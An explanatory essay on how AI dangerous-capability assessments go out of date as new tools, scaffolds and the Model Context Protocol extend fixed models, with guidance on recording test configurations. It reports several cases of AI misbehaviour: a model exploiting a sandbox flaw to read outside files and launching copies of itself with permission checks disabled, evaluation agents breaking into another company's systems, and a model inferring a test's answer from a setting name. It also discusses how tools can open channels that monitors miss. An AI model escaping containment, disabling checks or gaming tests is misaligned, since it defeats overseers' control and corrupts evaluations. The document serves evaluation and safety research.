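# Keeping AI capability assessments current as new tools and integrations appear

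## Why a test result for an unchanged model can go out of date

AI companies test a new model before release to see whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or working out how to make a chemical weapon. A capability assessment is the overall judgement they draw from these tests and other evidence. Companies and regulators use it to help decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. But testers can only use the software that exists at the time. When people later connect the model to new programs, services and machines, it may manage tasks that it failed in the test, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

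The tools built around a model can change within weeks, as they did for GPT-4, a language model from the US company OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*), along with its safety assessment, the *GPT-4 System Card*. Nine days later, on 23 March, OpenAI announced plugins, which let its chatbot ChatGPT call on outside services. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023), only a small set of users would have them at first. On 30 March, a developer named Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* describes as splitting a user's goal into subtasks and automating them with OpenAI's models.

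OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts, in fields from cybersecurity to nuclear risk, to probe GPT-4. One outside group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers and gather resources without human direction. ARC put it in a simple loop that let it run code, reason step by step and hand work to copies of itself. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiring a human through the errand service TaskRabbit. GPT-4 was ineffective at the overall job. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the failure to hallucinations and to complex plans that failed in execution. It adds that people gave the model heavy help in the best-known part of the test, where a TaskRabbit worker solved a CAPTCHA for it. Another tester gave GPT-4 tools to search the literature and the web, look up molecules in a database,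 check what chemical suppliers sell and plan syntheses. With these it found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug.

The assessment therefore included tools from the start, but the second half of March brought tools with more variety and reach. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* introduced a web browser, a code interpreter and services from twelve outside companies, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier, for models that could otherwise only "emit text". OpenAI ran separate adversarial tests on the plugins and found that, without safeguards, they could send fraudulent email or bypass safety restrictions. Auto-GPT came from outside OpenAI, and anyone could download and alter it. Richards, quoted in DirectIndustry (2023), described it as turning "an advanced auto-complete" into an independent agent.

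In *ARC Evals new report*, published later in 2023, ARC's evaluations team still thought it highly unlikely that casual users could get GPT-4 close to autonomous replication without fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. But the team also found that the quality of the surrounding software and prompts made a significant difference, and it saw many ways to make its own agents more capable. The early 2023 result remains an accurate record of GPT-4's failure in ARC's loop, but the inference that GPT-4 cannot replicate holds only until somebody builds a much better loop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes findings that predate a system's new tools as incomplete.

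### The model and what surrounds it

Strictly speaking, a model is a very large set of numbers, the weights, together with the rules for computing an output from them. Training sets the weights. A system is the model plus everything people have attached to it. A tool is a program, data source or device that the model can call to get information or act, and the scaffold is the software that carries out those calls. In the agents that METR (formerly ARC's evaluations team) built, the scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of the types of action available. The model picks an action, receives the result and picks again.

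A model's affordances are all the tools, permissions, resources and opportunities to act that it has in a given setting. OpenAI's first browsing plugin could read web pages but not submit forms, so it gave the model fewer affordances than an ordinary browser would. A test's configuration is the exact combination of model version, scaffold, tools, permissions and budgets that the testers used.

A model that can only write text can give sound instructions for putting a website online, including how to rent a server, install the software and register a name, but a person has to carry them out. With a terminal for typing commands to a computer, the model can install the software itself, read the error messages and try again. Adding a browser lets it compare hosting companies and fill in their forms, but it still can't pay. With a payment account, it can finish the job. A test of whether the model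 can put a website online unaided would have given a score of zero for the first three configurations and perhaps a high score for the fourth, even though the model's weights never changed.

Long tasks can show the same kind of jump even when no tool is missing. Suppose a job has twenty steps that must all succeed, and the model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right. It finishes the job about 12% of the time (0.9^20). A scaffold that checks the work and raises the rate per step to 97% raises the rate for the whole job to about 54%. These figures are only an illustration, since real steps are not independent, but a score on whole tasks can easily hide how close a model is to succeeding. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that a later model with the relevant tools scored 0% over 100 trials on replication tasks, although it completed some of the substeps.

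Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance they can from a model, through better prompts, tools, scaffolds and sometimes fine-tuning. They then compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set one such threshold for hacking at the point where a model lets a technical non-expert work as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice.

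### Three reasons for a higher score

If a model scores higher on a second test a year after the first, the first testers may have under-elicited it, meaning they missed ability that methods available at the time could have brought out. New tools or scaffolds may have appeared between the tests, or someone may have changed the weights.

A little notation keeps these apart. Write s(M, c) for the score of model M in configuration c, and A(t) for the set of configurations that people can build at time t. What the model can do at time t is then the best score anywhere in that set:

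C(t) = max s(M, c), over all c in A(t)

The first testers, at time t0, try some of the configurations in A(t0) and report the best score they find. Measurement error aside, that score cannot exceed C(t0), the best score that any configuration in A(t0) can reach, and the gap between the two is under-elicitation. New tools and scaffolds enlarge A, so C(t) rises or stays the same. It can fall only if something useful is removed from A, such as the plugins OpenAI has since retired. Changing the weights would replace M with a different model, so for a fixed model, only a change in A can make a fully elicited result go out of date.

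More than one of these reasons can apply to the same test, as with ARC's assessment of GPT-4. ARC could not fine-tune the model, so it may not have brought out everything the model could do. It also tested earlier versions, and the released version had a longer context length and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged both limitations and wrote that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before it could judge reliably. Even with those changes, the assessment would not have covered Auto-GPT, which did not exist yet.

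A test can miss a capability because elicitation was weak or because the method that reveals it was not yet known, and the two cases can be hard to distinguish. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) noted in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could raise its performance significantly. Any tester could have done this without new software, but hardly anyone knew to try it. Goemans and colleagues would ideally have testers continue until no known approach would predictably yield a large improvement. This standard is demanding, and it shifts as new methods become known, so a team can meet it in March and fall short of it in April without having made a mistake.

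A new scaffold can make a model perform worse. *DCAS* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, found that every fine-tuned model it tested did worse on at least one scaffold other than the one used in its training. It calls a benchmark score "methodologically incomplete" if the scaffold isn't named. For a danger assessment, drops in performance matter less than gains, because a user who wants the ability can use whichever scaffold works best.

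Continual learning is a different problem. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes models whose weights update while people use them, so the model that was tested soon no longer exists. The essay reports that this had not arrived at scale for leading models as of January 2026. It treats an evaluation of an ordinary frozen model as valid until the next update. The weights do stay fixed until then, but changes to the rest of the system can make the evaluation out of date sooner. Even if GPT-4's weights stayed the same throughout the second half of March 2023, its affordances changed twice in that time.

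### How researchers put the problem in 2023

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argued for testing models after release. They reasoned that evaluation results feed into a risk assessment, which is used to decide whether a model is safe to deploy and which guardrails it needs. Anything that could raise the risk afterwards weakens the basis for that decision.

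They saw two ways for this to happen. First, the model may behave in unanticipated ways, because no tester can foresee everything it will do in a complex environment where users find new applications and prompting strategies. They asked developers to monitor use and incidents, and to build new evaluations from what they see. Second, the developer may release an update, such as fine-tuning or expanded access to external tools. If such an update could increase risk, they wrote, developers should evaluate it "before launch", and a large change could mean repeating the whole process.

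They classed new tools as "updates to the model", although adding a tool doesn't change the model's weights. They suggested measuring the size of a change by the amount of extra training or by the improvement on key benchmarks. Adding a tool involves no extra training, so only the benchmarks can show the size of that change. They also wanted evaluators to study models with and without such additions.

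Their rule fits plugins well because OpenAI controlled that launch, and it did test first. The rule fits Auto-GPT less well, because a model's developer has no launch to hold back when someone else publishes a scaffold. Auto-GPT falls under unanticipated behaviour, where the developer's duty is to notice it and then test, and by then people are already using the scaffold. Shevlane and colleagues conceded a related limit, which is that a model might one day use as tools other models that did not exist when it was evaluated.

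*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "post-deployment enhancements" for changes that can make a deployed model more capable, including new tools and fine-tuning. It compares a model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with her tools. A model and its tools can improve as a whole while the model stays largely unchanged. The paper notes that most tools models used in 2023 had been built for people, and predicts that capabilities might improve faster once companies start building tools for models. It says developers should repeat the risk assessment and update the safeguards if significant new information about a deployed model's capabilities comes to light.

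O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) focused on speed in *Deployment corrections*, a framework for responding when a released model turns out to be dangerous. A new base model takes months to develop, but a new method of tool use or a new agent framework can extend existing models much faster. O'Brien and colleagues doubted that testing before release could fully account for such gains. All three papers argued from examples and reasoning, which is enough to show that a test result can go out of date, but measuring the size of the gains requires experiments.

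### Why arguments from inability are the most exposed

How much a new tool matters depends on what the developer has claimed. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments by what they rest on. An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument holds that it could not do so given the measures that restrain it, such as monitoring of its outputs. A trustworthiness argument holds that it would behave well even though it could do harm. (They also foresaw a time when people would defer to credible AI advisers.)

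An inability argument goes roughly as follows. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out how someone might cause harm with the system if it were unrestricted. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are simpler tests that anyone pursuing those strategies would have to be able to pass. The model fails them, even after fine-tuning. The developer must also argue that the model will keep failing throughout its deployment, and that the red team was about as good at finding strategies as real users will be. New tools and scaffolds cast doubt on both claims. Clymer and colleagues said that red teams will probably not discover the best scaffold for a task.

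The claim is also very broad. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". This covers every configuration in A(t), including those that nobody has built yet, so one working counterexample is enough to disprove it. The evidence, however, comes from a handful of configurations at t0.

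Clymer and colleagues proposed two solutions. The developer can show a safety margin, for instance by testing easier versions of the dangerous task and finding that the model fails those too. They asked for a large margin because they thought it hard to rule out that later scaffolds would make even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, dangerous. Alternatively, the developer can monitor the progress of scaffolds and reassess. Monitoring helps only if the developer can still withdraw the model, which requires keeping the weights secure. A company that has published the weights can't recall the copies, so its safety argument depends on the margin alone. Goemans and colleagues added that some people who improve scaffolds have reasons to keep quiet about it, so a developer who monitors progress still needs conservative thresholds.

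Control arguments are less exposed because they already assume the model has the capability. If a new tool makes a model better at designing weapons, a developer's case based on monitoring still holds as long as the monitoring works. But this depends on a smaller inability claim, that neither the model nor its users can get past the controls, which developers support with the same kind of proxy tasks. A tool that opens a channel the monitor does not cover would invalidate that claim. Trustworthiness arguments can also go out of date, because a model may behave differently when it has more options than it had during evaluation.

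In 2024 Goemans and colleagues observed that developers largely argued their current systems were safe because the systems lacked dangerous capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that systems would eventually cross the capability thresholds and developers would have to argue from safeguards instead. This change can happen one danger at a time, so a developer may rely on safeguards for one danger and on the model's inability for another. Each inability argument grows more fragile as the model approaches the threshold. A scaffold that adds five points to a test score hardly matters for a model forty points below the threshold, but it can push a model three points below over it.

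## Recording which tools and settings a test covered

Like ARC's result for GPT-4, any test a model fails is evidence about one configuration. If a model fails to break into a test network, the tester has learned only that it failed with the tools, time and instructions it had that day, which is a much narrower claim than "the model cannot break into networks". Even the narrower claim is useful later only if somebody recorded the configuration.

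A successful break-in, unlike a failed attempt, remains valid evidence when new tools appear, because it proves that at least one configuration makes a break-in possible. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023) argued more generally in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* that tests of behaviour can show that a system has an ability but can't conclusively show that it lacks one.

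A score of zero is also ambiguous. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model could score zero on a short test because it refused the task, and so didn't try, or because it succeeds only once in fifty runs, and so isn't reliable. It could also score zero because it ran out of time or couldn't find a way to begin.

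### Present and reachable capabilities

Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, distinguish three kinds of capability. Contextual capabilities are what a system can do right now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position. In their example, GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself but could do so if it had a web browser, by finding an online calculator. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do with any affordances. A chatbot whose weights are in cold storage still has the absolute capability to chat, but not the contextual capability.

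For a single task, the notation from the previous section puts these in order. Let c0 be the present configuration and R(c0) the set of configurations obtainable from it at time t, including c0 itself. Then:

s(M, c0) ≤ max s(M, c), over all c in R(c0) ≤ C(t)

A single test measures the term on the left. Release decisions usually depend on the middle term, C(t), because users can add tools that the test left out, such as a browser that takes five minutes to install. Absolute capability is at least as high as C(t), because it also allows for tools that nobody has invented yet.

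A model can use some permissions to gain others. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of a model that can create cloud accounts and manage passwords, which lets it allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own level of access. Sharkey and colleagues worried that a very capable system with only a terminal for talking to researchers might persuade them to connect it to the internet.

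A model may also have more access than its testers intended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an outside test in which Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. In very rare cases during internal use, the model also launched copies of itself with permission checks disabled. A list of intended permissions would have been wrong in both situations, so testers need to check such a list against the logs.

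Sharkey and colleagues recommended an audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances, including its plugins, scaffolds and guardrails. They gave similar advice for changes to system prompts and to databases that a model searches, because adding a manual for hacking software to either could give the system a skill it lacked. To judge such a change, an auditor needs a record of the earlier setup.

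### The configuration record

The record below is for an invented test. Model K starts on one computer in a simulated company network and must copy a file from a database server. It fails in all ten attempts. In its best attempt, it finds a flaw in the server's software and crashes the software, but can't use the crash to take control of the server.

| Field | What it is for | Entry for the invented test |
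|---|---|---|
| Model version | Ties the result to one set of weights | Model K, snapshot of 2 June 2026, variant trained without refusals |
| Scaffold and its version | Lets another tester run the same software | In-house agent loop, version 2.4, one agent; prompts saved with the logs |
| Tools and permissions | Shows which actions the model could take | Terminal, Python and network scanner; ordinary user rights on one machine; no debugger or browser |
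| Network access | Shows whether the model could look things up or download programs | Simulated network only; no internet |
| Token and time budget | Shows whether the model got stuck or ran out of time or text | 2 million tokens (units of text) or 8 hours per attempt, whichever came first |
| Number of attempts | Separates occasional success from reliable success | 10 attempts; success only if the file leaves the server |
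| Human help | Separates the model's work from people's | Starting prompt only; an engineer restarted a crashed machine twice |
| Safeguards | Separates refusal from inability | All filters on inputs and outputs off |
| Date | Shows which tools and methods existed | 8–12 June 2026 |

Model K could succeed a quarter of the time and still fail ten times in a row. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of ten straight failures is (1 − p)^10, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%. After a hundred straight failures, the same calculation puts the upper limit on p at about 3%.

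How testers count successes also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by Irregular, a security company, of Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The model solved nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The count of scenarios solved at least once shows whether an attack is possible, while the average success rate better indicates how dependable the model would be.

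Time limits can decide a test's result. OpenAI's own experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a build that turned out to lack some of the protections in the public release. They then asked it to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Under Model K's eight-hour limit, the same test would have ended in failure. The experts could only supervise for safety and check results, not offer ideas. But people noticed the problem with the build and set the second task, and the record should include this as human help.

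Safeguards can move a score across a threshold. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat, with 80% as the level of concern. Astra scored 63% but refused many questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score was 90%. The model's true ability lies somewhere between these two scores, and OpenAI used the higher one as a cautious upper limit.

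Even a full table will leave out some details, so testers should also keep the environment and the logs. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many did. By reading transcripts, OpenAI found that some earlier versions of the model had worked out that there was only one, because a setting in the test software had "single_true" in its name.

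### Assumptions that would void the result

The configuration record describes a past event, so it never goes out of date. A second list should state what has to remain true of the present for the old result to support a decision. For Model K it might read:

- The model has no access to a debugger, which would show it why the server crashed.
- It has no internet access and so can't download published attack code.
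- One copy works alone, without others to divide up the search for flaws.
- No run lasts longer than 8 hours or uses more than 2 million tokens.
- No security expert steers the model.
- The weights stay private, so outsiders can't fine-tune them.

The list for a biology test might include "the user has no way to order laboratory work", because a model that can design a sound experiment is more dangerous when it can also send the design to a laboratory and read the results. European Union rules call for a similar statement from developers, describing the conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold.

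The logs of failed runs are the best source for this list. Wherever the model got stuck, the tester can ask what would have let it continue. Model K's list should include the debugger but probably not a missing spreadsheet program.

Testers may also discover while writing the list that an assumption is already false. Debuggers are free, and anyone who can give Model K a terminal can install one. When the testers finished the June test, its result was therefore already a poor guide to what people could get Model K to do, and they should have repeated the test with a debugger before release.

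### What developers disclose

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, defines a Critical level of hacking ability. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention. The definition doesn't mention tools. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, found that Astra could do these things "with the right tools and access".

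This wording is more accurate than a bare "can", and because the finding is positive, new tools won't overturn it. But it doesn't specify which tools are the right ones. The system card, published two days later, gives most of the setup for the expert tests. Astra ran in the standard version of Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for coding agents, at the "Ultra" setting for reasoning effort. It had web access, up to 64 subagents to which it could delegate work, the target's source code, and tools such as debuggers and disassemblers. OpenAI withheld the product names and detailed configurations to protect systems that may still have the flaws. That is a good reason not to publish a full record, but OpenAI could still keep one and show it to later testers in confidence.

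Negative findings in the same card depend more heavily on the setup. In one biology test, Astra had to predict which variants of a virus shell would assemble properly. Using an ordinary processor, Python and web search, it scored 0.528, below the provisional Critical threshold of 0.600. More computing power or specialised biology software might close that gap. OpenAI calls its results a "lower bound" and warns that longer runs, fine-tuning or different scaffolds could bring out more capability.

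Network access varied between the tests in the card. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access, while Irregular tested it without public internet and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges in exploiting known flaws, entirely offline. It had a strong reason, since agents running that evaluation had earlier broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But a restriction that makes a test safer can also make the model look less capable than it would be if an attacker used it, which is another reason to record the restriction.

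Anthropic is clearest about model version and safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos is available to vetted users. Anthropic states which of the two each section of the card covers, and that tests used the final snapshots unless otherwise noted. It describes Mythos inconsistently, in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none. A second Anthropic *System Card* (2026), for Claude Opus 5.5, reports that its agent safety tests covered two settings, the coding scaffold Claude Code and computer use, without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. OpenAI's published cyber scores for Astra likewise reflect Daybreak Blue, a special access programme for security work, rather than what ordinary customers get.

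Safeguards can affect results even on harmless tasks. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and that Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards. With the previous Fable, paddo reports, a filter had passed the hardest tasks to a different model, Opus 4.8. A record that lists safeguards as on should therefore name any fallback model, because that model may have produced some of the answers. This is still relevant because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model under two names.

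Other companies disclose much less about the products they build on these models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It covered eight kinds of safety information for each agent, and 135 of the 240 entries had nothing public. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Some companies may test more than they publish. The researchers asked all of them for corrections, but only four sent substantive comments.

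Almost all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a customer can often find a system card for the underlying model, but that card describes a different configuration. Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting tools, and nine explicitly let the customer choose the model. Staufer and colleagues point out that with products that let businesses build their own agents, neither the maker nor the customer can fully see what the other has contributed. Perhaps nobody can fill in every field of the record.

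### Telling a gain from a change of method

Suppose a year later a second team runs Model K on the same simulated network, and it takes the file in four of ten attempts. If the first report recorded only that the model failed, the second team can't explain the difference. A new debugger may have made the model more capable, the first team may have stopped each run after eight hours while the second allowed a day, or the two teams may have counted success differently. With the full record, the second team can rerun the old configuration. Another ten failures would suggest that the new setup explains the gain. Several successes would mean that the first team was unlucky or that something outside the record has changed.

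OpenAI's tests of Astra included changes of this kind. For ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, OpenAI changed the scoring and the software that runs the test, which together raised scores slightly. It also replaced the grader in another test, SEC-bench Pro, after finding that the public version limited how high a model could score. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could therefore score higher in September than in its own system card without being more capable. OpenAI disclosed the changes and warned readers against comparing scores across cards, but "slightly" is too vague for anyone to correct the old numbers.

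Outside formal safety tests, the effects of the model and the scaffold can be even harder to separate. When OpenAI launched Astra, it also updated Codex to make computer use faster, and reported a single 1.9-fold speed-up for the new model and scaffold combined. Separating their contributions would require running the new model in the old scaffold or the old model in the new one. That requires the old version to still exist, so testers should archive the scaffold itself along with its version number.

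## Tracking tool protocols, plugins and connectors

The record of Model K's test lists the tools the model had in June 2026. To keep the assessment current, somebody has to watch for tools that have appeared since. Many of these now connect to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. A tool protocol like MCP lets any compatible AI application find and call any compatible tool, so a model can gain access to a new tool that its developer has never heard of.

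### How a model calls an outside service

To offer a ChatGPT plugin in 2023, a company described its service in a standard format, listing each operation and the information it needed. ChatGPT added this description to the text the model read. When a user asked for a flight, for example, the model wrote a request in the right format, and ChatGPT's software sent it to the travel company and added the reply to the model's text.

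In June 2023 OpenAI gave developers a more general version, function calling. The developer supplies a list of functions with their names, descriptions and inputs. The model replies with the name of a function and the inputs to use, and the developer's program runs the function. Any program could now act on a model's output, but each developer still had to write the code connecting every function to an outside service.

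MCP standardises that connection. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, describe its three parts. The host is the application that contains the model, such as a chat program or a code editor. A server is a program that offers tools, for instance for searching a database. The host creates one client for each server, and the client passes messages between the two. A call goes like this:

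1. The client asks the server for its tools. The server returns a list with the name, description and inputs of each one.
2. The host merges the lists from all its servers and shows them to the model.
3. The model picks a tool and writes the inputs, for example a tool named "search" and the word "otters".
4. The client sends these to the server.
5. The server runs the search and returns the result, which the host adds to the model's text.

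The model then answers the user or picks another tool.

The client fetches the list of tools while the application is running, so a server's owner can add a tool that connected models can soon call without any update to the application. Since July 2026, servers have also specified how long clients may keep a list before fetching it again. A tester who writes "GitHub server connected" in the configuration record therefore records very little about which tools were available, unless they also save that day's list.

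### Why a shared standard speeds growth

Suppose 20 AI applications each need to work with 500 services. Without a standard, developers have to build a link for every pair, or 20 × 500 = 10,000 links. With a standard, each application and each service needs one adapter, or 20 + 500 = 520 adapters. Adding another service then takes one new adapter instead of 20 new links, and that adapter makes the service available in all 20 applications.

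The real saving is smaller, because even with an adapter, developers still have to set up who may log in to what. The Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) reports that they spend most of their integration time on authorisation. Even so, it quotes Tina Schuchman, a Microsoft vice president, as saying that MCP took the company's Foundry platform from dozens of integrations to thousands.

Tools can also do things together that none can do alone, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. Five hundred services make 124,750 pairs. In 2025, 81% of the 341 clients that Guo and colleagues examined could connect to only one server at a time, so they couldn't have used those pairs. By September 2026, a single request to ChatGPT to prepare for a meeting might involve a calendar, Slack messages, emails and documents, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged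 as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

### How the protocol itself has changed

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) gives the main dates. MCP added support for remote servers in March 2025, along with a way to authorise access to them, so users no longer had to run servers on their own computers. A preview of an official registry, a central list of servers, followed in September. In December 2025, MCP moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation.

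The release of 28 July 2026 made the protocol stateless. Before that, a client and server opened each session with a handshake, and the server had to store the session for later requests. Now each request carries everything the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it. This makes a popular tool easier to offer to millions of people, though it gives a model no new ability.

Other additions do change what a fixed model can do. One of them, Tasks, began as an experiment in the November 2025 specification. Claude previously had to wait for each tool call to finish before continuing. As 凤凰网's *Claude的MCP迎来升级* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains, Claude can now hand a slow job to a server, carry on with other work and collect the result later. It can also hand over a whole agent workflow. If a different model runs that workflow, the result depends partly on a model that the original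 assessment did not cover.

A skill is a set of written instructions, such as a step-by-step procedure, that a server provides alongside its tools. Jones (2026), in *Skills Over MCP*, compares skills to a product manual. The Model Context Protocol's Skills working group merged the final specification on 13 September 2026, and Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public beta on 24 November. Shopify, for example, uses skills to help Claude design and update a merchant's online shop from start to finish.

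Skills could deliver a hacking manual of the kind that worried Sharkey and colleagues without the user installing anything, because skills update along with the server. Anthropic turned the feature on by default for its Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers. Microsoft's *Discover Agent Skills from MCP servers in .NET* (2026) promotes the same convenience to companies, where a central team can publish a skill once and every agent in the organisation receives it. A configuration can therefore change without any action by the user or the model's developer.

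Events let a server notify an agent when something happens. *The dream of real-time MCP (and what stands in the way)* (Shapiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is restocking an online shop when a person starts editing one of the products. The agent notices, waits for the person to finish and then continues. OpenAI's *MCP Events* explains how developers can offer event subscriptions in ChatGPT plugins, which now use MCP. With Events, an agent can monitor a process for days without having to keep checking for changes or wait for a user to ask.

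A draft extension for files would widen the range of jobs a model can do. At present, a model has trouble passing a large file to a service because the contents would have to go through the text it reads. Under the draft, the client sends the file straight to storage, and the model handles only its name, type and size. The Model Context Protocol Blog gives the example of a 41-megabyte PDF. The host must first get the user's approval or, if no user is present, follow a policy set in advance.

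An MCP server can now pause in the middle of a job to ask the user a question, which can make an agent safer. For example, GitHub could make the user type a repository's name before an agent deletes it, and the database company Supabase could ask the user before an agent runs a command that destroys data. The feature is called Elicitation, but it is unrelated to the elicitation that testers do. It protects people only if the server's developer chooses to use it, so an assessor should check whether each important server does.

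Testers can prepare for some of these changes in advance. In November 2026 the maintainers moved to two specification releases a year, on the last Tuesday of March and September, with the next due on 30 March 2027. Under the regular schedule, they stop accepting new features two and a half months before a release, and trial versions of the main software kits appear a month later. A tester could run an old test on a trial version about six weeks before the final one is public. Extensions can still arrive between releases, as the Skills extension did, and the group working on files hopes to finish before the end of 2026.

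### What the growth figures measure

MCP's supporters most often quote the number of downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), which contain ready-made code for building clients and servers. Monthly downloads rose from over 90 million in November 2025 to over 700 million in November 2026, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky. Automated systems often download the same kit again each time they build a program, so downloads measure developers' activity, not the number of people or tools.

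Monthly download totals also depend on which kits people count. On the same day in July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million and the Model Context Protocol Blog reported close to half a billion.

Tool calls are a closer measure of actual use. The Agentic AI Foundation reported that ChatGPT users' calls to MCP tools in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, after more than doubling in a single month. It gave no absolute number, so the January level may have been low. The growth combines more users, more connections and more calls per request, and it came while OpenAI was extending ChatGPT's MCP support to tools that take actions. That extension matters more than the growth in calls when judging an old assessment, because it changed what the model could do for each user.

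Server counts are readily available but easy to misread. In the summer of 2025, Guo and colleagues collected entries from six online marketplaces and removed duplicates, leaving 16,950 servers and 363 clients. After they discarded empty projects, unchanged copies and abandoned prototypes, 8,060 servers and 341 clients remained, or 8,401 valid projects. More than half of the listed servers were therefore of little or no use. In one marketplace, MCP Market, barely a quarter passed.

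The official MCP registry had close to 2,000 entries in November 2025, according to modelcontextprotocol.info's *One Year of MCP* (2025). On 5 December 2026, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* showed 78,140 listings, nearly all from that registry. It had install counts for only 24,806 of them, which totaled 99.1 million installs over 30 days. Ten listings accounted for 64.4 million of those installs, or 65%.

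Even the install counts are upper limits on MCP use, because each one counts installs of the software package that a listing names, and people may install that package for reasons unrelated to MCP. Two of the top ten, "color-space" and "e2e", are general-purpose components. Further down, two Amazon listings have the same count, 1,289,880, presumably because they name the same package and AgentMarketIndex has counted it twice.

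In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, found 177,436 public tools on 19,388 servers as of February 2026, up from about 4,900 thirteen months earlier. Stein used a language model to sort them into tools that read information, tools that analyse it and tools that act on something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human experts agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time.

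Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads going to action tools rose from 27% to 65%, mostly because of general tools for operating a browser or a computer. The exact percentages are less reliable than the trend. Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers and counted each install as one use of every tool on the server, so a server with twenty tools counts twenty times as much as a server with one. The data also exclude the ready-made connectors in products such as Claude, and private tools that companies build for themselves. Still, the rise is large enough that some real shift towards action is very likely.

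### Why counting servers says little about capability

A new server lets people build more configurations, but it raises C(t), the best score any configuration can reach, only if one of the new configurations beats all the existing ones. If many calendar servers already exist, adding another probably won't change C(t).

Suppose a job has three steps, and a model succeeds at each of the first two 90% of the time but never at the third, so it never finishes the job. A thousand new servers that help only with the first two steps would leave its success rate at zero. One server that raises success at the third step to 50% would raise the success rate for the whole job to about 40% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5). On a chart of server growth, that one server would barely be visible next to the thousand.

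General tools make the count even less informative. A model with a browser can already use any service that has a website, so a dedicated server for that service may only make access faster or more reliable. But one new server can also give models access to a whole field. ROS MCP connects models to robots that run on the widely used Robot Operating System, from robot dogs to industrial machines, without changes to the robots' code. It is one entry in a registry, just like a server for naming objects in a 3D drawing.

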